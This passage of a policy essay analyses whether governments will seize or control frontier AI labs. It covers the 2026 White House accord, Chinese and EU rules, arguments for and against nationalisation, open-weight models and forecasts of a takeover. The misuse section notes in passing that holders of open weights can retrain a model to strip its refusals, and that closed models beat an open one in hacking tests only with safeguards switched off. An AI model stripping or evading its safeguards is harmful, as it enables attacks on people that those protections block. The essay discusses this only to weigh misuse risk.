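### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It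 gives the government no shares, votes or right to block a release.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal agencies' existing work. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the group will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and suggest better responses under existing powers.

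The task force's leaders have more power through their regular jobs than through the task force. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that they include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The FTC can bring antitrust cases, and the Pentagon is a large customer that has already shown it will exclude a supplier. However, Clayton described the aim as staying ahead of other countries and said that "the risk of not being first is high". An administration with that priority might hesitate to break up or slow down the leading company.

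### China and Europe

The Chinese government can influence a company with a very small shareholding. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The American government owns almost 10% of Intel but agreed not to take a board seat, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives.

China can also restrict exports of algorithms. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to include TikTok's recommendation system in a sale. A similar restriction could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a new model's weights abroad.

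Since August 2023, China has required Chinese companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules apply to services for people in mainland China, so they are not mainly aimed at companies that only publish weights for foreigners to download. This may partly explain why Chinese developers have been able to release open models so freely.

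The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the release of models. It exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation that closed developers must provide, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

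Some strong open models fall below the threshold. A common estimate is that pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per training token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 activates about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

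These European powers are closer to product safety law than to seizure. They include published criteria and a right to challenge decisions in court, and Anthropic had neither when it negotiated with Lutnick. They would not force a monopolist to share its model or lower its price.

### Whether the state protects incumbents

American officials justified nearly all of their actions by citing military needs, hacking or competition with China. The June order and the Pentagon's exclusion both hit one of the leading developers, so they are hard to explain as attempts to protect incumbents in general. They could still have helped particular competitors, such as OpenAI, which could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable.

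The terms on which the June order ended may give large companies a more lasting advantage. Anthropic could afford to train a new filter within weeks, provide computing power for government research and hold daily talks with officials. A start-up might not survive 18 days without its main product. If testing before release becomes a standard requirement for selling a leading model, new competitors will have to pay for it before they earn anything. Large developers may accept that cost for the sake of safety and still benefit, because smaller rivals find it harder to afford.

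The June order also gave customers a new reason to want open models. Spencer Fane advised companies buying AI services to require their suppliers to show that they could switch to a substitute, since the government might withdraw a model again without warning. A downloaded model guards against this because it keeps running on the customer's own machines when the developer has to shut down its service. A customer might accept a somewhat weaker model for that security, even if the closed one cost no more.

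## Expert arguments and forecasts about open copies and state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project," part of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person.

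### Whether governments will take over

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. He believes officials will recognise this late and then act very fast, as they did in March 2020, when much of the United States shut down within weeks and Congress approved trillions of dollars in Covid spending. He doubts that a private company could stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights, and he thinks no chief executive should command such a weapon. He also thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for a period when the situation may change every week.

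This prediction could come true without the government owning the laboratories. Aschenbrenner suggests that they might work for the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. He expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. After the emergency, companies would develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

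Aschenbrenner's prediction is so broad that it is hard to refute. By November 2026 officials were testing leading models and had briefly decided who could use some of them, but the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not funded a joint project. He could be wrong if the government moves as slowly as it did at first on the atomic bomb, which is his own comparison. The government initially gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the full-scale American effort began in December 1941, two years after Einstein's letter to the president. A company could build a superintelligence in less than two years, before the government had organised itself.

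*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum essay of March 2025, argues that governments will want AGI once they take it seriously and will try to stop others from building it. They could start informally, by sending a couple of officials to each laboratory to ask to follow its progress, with the possibility of legal action in the background. The essay mentions three earlier technologies that governments tried to control. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and missile technology somewhat, but failed with cryptography. Of the three, cryptography is the most like a file of model weights, because people can copy it very easily.

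The essay disclaims legal expertise and takes its summary of the relevant statutes from two chatbots, so its legal argument carries little weight. But the export order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that officials would act on a disputed reading of the law.

Others expect the government to keep adding controls without ever taking ownership. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams are closely tied to the rest of their business, so a takeover would be expensive and would meet fierce resistance in court and in Congress. Many officials also believe that private competition keeps the United States ahead. They can usually get the access, security and influence over customers they want by milder means.

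The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how these controls might build up. The government would first require information about models and computing power. It would then set conditions on who may use a model, and later draw the laboratories into classified work and decide who gets chips and power first. Full nationalisation would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. The article lists four possible triggers for stronger control: a model with a recognised dangerous ability, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

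Events in 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's, though his deadline has not passed. The main difference between the two accounts is how likely a crisis is. Neither lists high prices as a reason for a takeover, which is consistent with the history of US seizures.

### Whether a seized laboratory would keep working

jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a leading laboratory, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a government that took over a laboratory might lose the people who made it valuable. jhallard also expects seized weights to lose their value quickly, estimating that other closed models would overtake them within three months and that hobbyists might be running something better at home within a year.

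To stay ahead, the laboratory needs researchers whose judgement nobody has fully written down. Nuclear weapons design has the same problem. Many of the most important researchers are rich enough to resign, and California law lets them join a competitor. Meta offered researchers from other laboratories tens of millions of dollars each, but in jhallard's view it had still not caught up with the leaders.

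jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove restraints from its model. Staff work shorter hours and a few senior researchers leave. Investors worry that the government will take the company's technology, so it struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and security clearances then slow the work further. Customers drift away, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

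This thought experiment has had only one real test so far, and it was mild. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, bettors cut the odds that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 from 90% to 76%, but the odds soon recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Investors evidently did not panic, but bettors gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court, and losing one customer is much less serious than losing control of the company.

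The scenario also depends on competitors, because Anthropic's staff and customers can leave only when other companies offer similar jobs and models. A monopolist's customers would have no comparable supplier, and its researchers would have fewer good alternatives, although they could still retire, move abroad or do as little work as possible. Seizing a monopolist might therefore do less damage than seizing one of several leading companies. Even a laboratory that had stopped improving could keep selling its existing model at a lower price.

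Automated research could weaken jhallard's argument further. Suppose half the researchers leave after a seizure. If people had been doing all the work, output might fall by half. If AI had been doing 80% of it and could carry on without them, output would fall by only 10%. But if every project needed a researcher's decision, output might still fall by half, however much of the routine work AI did.

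jhallard accepts that this is an open question. Squeezing a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break it, whereas one run by 15 executives and a lot of automated research would be much more like a defence contractor. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If so, a patient government might get more from a takeover than one that acted now.

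### Public ownership and its opponents

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies for the public's benefit if investors lose faith in them. Leading models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and work much like one another. Open models only a few months behind are free to download. The companies might therefore fail even though many people depend on their products. Schneier and Sanders would turn the research side into something like a national laboratory and run the data centres as regulated utilities. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

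In this case open copies would help cause a takeover rather than prevent one. The government would be rescuing failing suppliers, as Britain did with British Steel, not restraining a profitable monopolist. The public would still have good open models if the companies failed, so the government would mainly gain the ability to train the next ones. That ability depends on the staff, and Schneier and Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let anyone who objected leave. If jhallard is right about researchers, this could waste much of what the government had rescued.

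In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both full government ownership of AI companies and milder forms of control such as equity stakes. He argues that companies find out what works by competing, and that officials with a share in AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technologies to support. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is most convincing while several companies compete. If one company had already shut out the others, a government takeover would have little competition left to damage. Thierer's reasoning would then support a measure that let rivals back in, such as the 1984 breakup of the Bell System.

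In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership by letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. The host government could still block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company.

Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is also extremely unequal.

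Votes could be much more concentrated than shares. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders' shares were all in the top class and made up 1% of the total, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too.

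One version of Bostrom's proposal has a single AGI company. To help it win, governments could restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals without antitrust action. They would also make the company as hard to seize as possible, partly by placing data centres in several countries. These measures would deliberately create a monopoly and weaken government seizure as a check on it. Customers would have to rely on regulators and on shareholders, who earn more when prices are high. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, but the version with several would protect buyers much better.

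### Open copies and the misuse objection

People who distrust both governments and large companies have a reason to prefer open copies, because then nobody controls the only version. The European think tank CFG argues in *Advanced AI possible futures* that open-weight models prevent power from becoming concentrated but require strong defences against misuse.

Aschenbrenner thinks open release would give American work to China, which could build more data centres and take fewer precautions. He thinks it would also give terrorists and hostile states new weapons. He expected the cost of computing power to leave only two or three leading developers, with open models a couple of years behind. He was right that volunteers would be priced out, but open models have lagged by months rather than years, and many of the best have come from China.

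His worry about misuse is harder to dismiss. Someone who has the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't cut off that person's access. Anthropic switched off two closed models within hours in June 2026, but Moonshot could not have done the same with downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

Defenders of open release reply that critics should count only a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what people could already do. If a criminal group would succeed in 5% of its attacks with existing tools and 6% with a new open model, the release adds one percentage point to its success rate. The existing tools include textbooks, search engines, older open models and closed models whose safeguards attackers can bypass. Anthropic used much the same argument in June to defend Fable 5, a closed model.

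K3's marginal risk has to be measured against tools that attackers can get. In the British and American hacking tests, the closed models that did far better than K3 had their safeguards switched off, and criminals can't normally buy them in that state. The difference in scores is therefore of little use for estimating that risk, and a test against older open models would be more useful.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new model made attackers 20% more likely to succeed, a 1% chance of success would rise to about 6% after ten releases, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. They benefit most if they get a powerful model before attackers do, as the institutions with early access to Mythos did. A capability lag of several months gives them time to make repairs, but it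 also lets the monopolist charge a high price during that time.

### A monopoly in the hands of the state

Government seizure of a monopolist transfers its power without necessarily reducing it. Aschenbrenner accepts this and thinks the government is the safer owner. He argues that by the time a company has superintelligence, it will have automated most of its staff, so its chief executive could overthrow the government without employees' help. A government has elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have long restrained armed forces capable of seizing power.

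But generals can stop a coup by refusing orders only if the person attempting it needs their cooperation. Bostrom warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence work, propaganda, policing and warfare. A president or military commander who controlled such a system would need far fewer people to obey. Aschenbrenner distrusts a private company because of this automation, but it also weakens one of the checks he relies on when he trusts the government.

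Secrecy could weaken the other checks. Only a few members of Congress knew about the atomic bomb project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner says Congress should be informed this time and suggests that the Senate confirm the leaders of a government AI project. Senators would still need reliable information about what those leaders were doing.

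The strongest reason to have one project is that fewer developers means fewer chances of a disaster. If each of four projects had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%. With a single project, it would be 5%.

Merging the projects could also make the remaining one more dangerous. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* points out that government control could make the race between countries more hostile, which would encourage each side to hurry. In the example, merging stops being safer once it raises the remaining project's risk above 18.5%. The calculation also leaves out the danger that someone will deliberately use the only project to take power. If there were several projects, the others might notice and resist.

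A government with the only advanced system would also have a reason to suppress copies. Aschenbrenner expects the government project to enforce limits on who else may develop superintelligence, and the forum essay predicts that states will stop private developers. Seizure could therefore remove open copies, the other check on monopoly, within the country.

Open copies would be harder to remove abroad. The Cairo Review argues that American intervention makes Chinese open models more attractive, because foreign customers want a supply that Washington can't interrupt. China could keep publishing these models even if the United States nationalised every American laboratory. But the forum essay suggests that the two governments might agree to keep AGI from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The rest of the world could then be left without open copies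 of the best models or any say in how the two governments used them.

### Forecasts of a takeover

The most careful forecast comes from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They asked the participants who would build the first AI system able to make AI research ten times faster, assuming it appeared in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials could decide when training started and stopped and the government received the finished model.

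On average, participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance, which *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* divides into five forms.

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| A contract with one company | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company during development | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

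Nationalisation and compulsion together account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points. Both figures are conditional on the system arriving first in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that is 50%, the overall probability of nationalisation or compulsion is 3.5%. The forecast excludes cases where the government takes control only after the company has finished the system, and three participants thought the government was more likely to act at that point.

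Participants disagreed a lot and were unsure of their estimates. The forecasters gave 28% and the policy experts 40%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Participants also saw data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of the AI developments. Weighting all five categories of innovation equally gave 59%, well above the participants' average estimate. Four participants expected the government to leave development to private companies, and four thought the technology might arrive too soon for the government to organise a project.

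Online forecasts vary even more. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, hosts the questions *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025) and *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, as well as one on whether the first AGI will come from a nationalised organisation. People on Manifold bet play money on questions such as *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*. Octagon AI reports the price of a prediction market on a similar question.

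| Event | Probability | Source | Participants | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first AGI comes from a nationalised organisation | 12% | Metaculus | 69 | December 2024 |
| A top American laboratory is nationalised by 2030 | 42% | Manifold | Not shown | February 2025 |
| The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | Metaculus | 82 | November 2025 |
| The US government functionally seizes Anthropic by the end of 2027 | 14% | Manifold | About 4 | April 2026 |
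| The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | Octagon AI | Not shown | June 2026 |
| "Hard" nationalisation of a frontier AI company before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus | 2 | Undated |
| "Soft" nationalisation of a frontier AI company before 2030 | 75% | Metaculus | 2 | Undated |

The last two rows are the opinions of two people. The increase from 20% to 40% between November 2025 and June 2026 may reflect the government's disputes with Anthropic, but the second question also allows an extra year and had different forecasters. The Anthropic question counts any power to override the company's leaders on core decisions, including model releases, so a long-lasting order could satisfy it without a change of ownership.

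Industry leaders have mostly avoided giving numerical forecasts. According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they took people's office jobs and refused to help the armed forces.

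Some scenarios describe how events might unfold without giving odds. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), as Anderson-Samways and Delaney summarise it, the government forms a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls its main training and release decisions. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. The participants focused on improving the government's understanding of AI and setting up a framework for working with companies.

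None of these forecasts covers the case where one company has no close rival. The workshop participants favoured a consortium partly because they thought the government would not want to pick a winner and would want expertise from several companies. With a monopolist, the government would not have to choose between rivals, and most of the expertise would be in one company. The government would then be more likely to offer that company a contract, and would have fewer alternatives to compulsion or nationalisation if the company refused.
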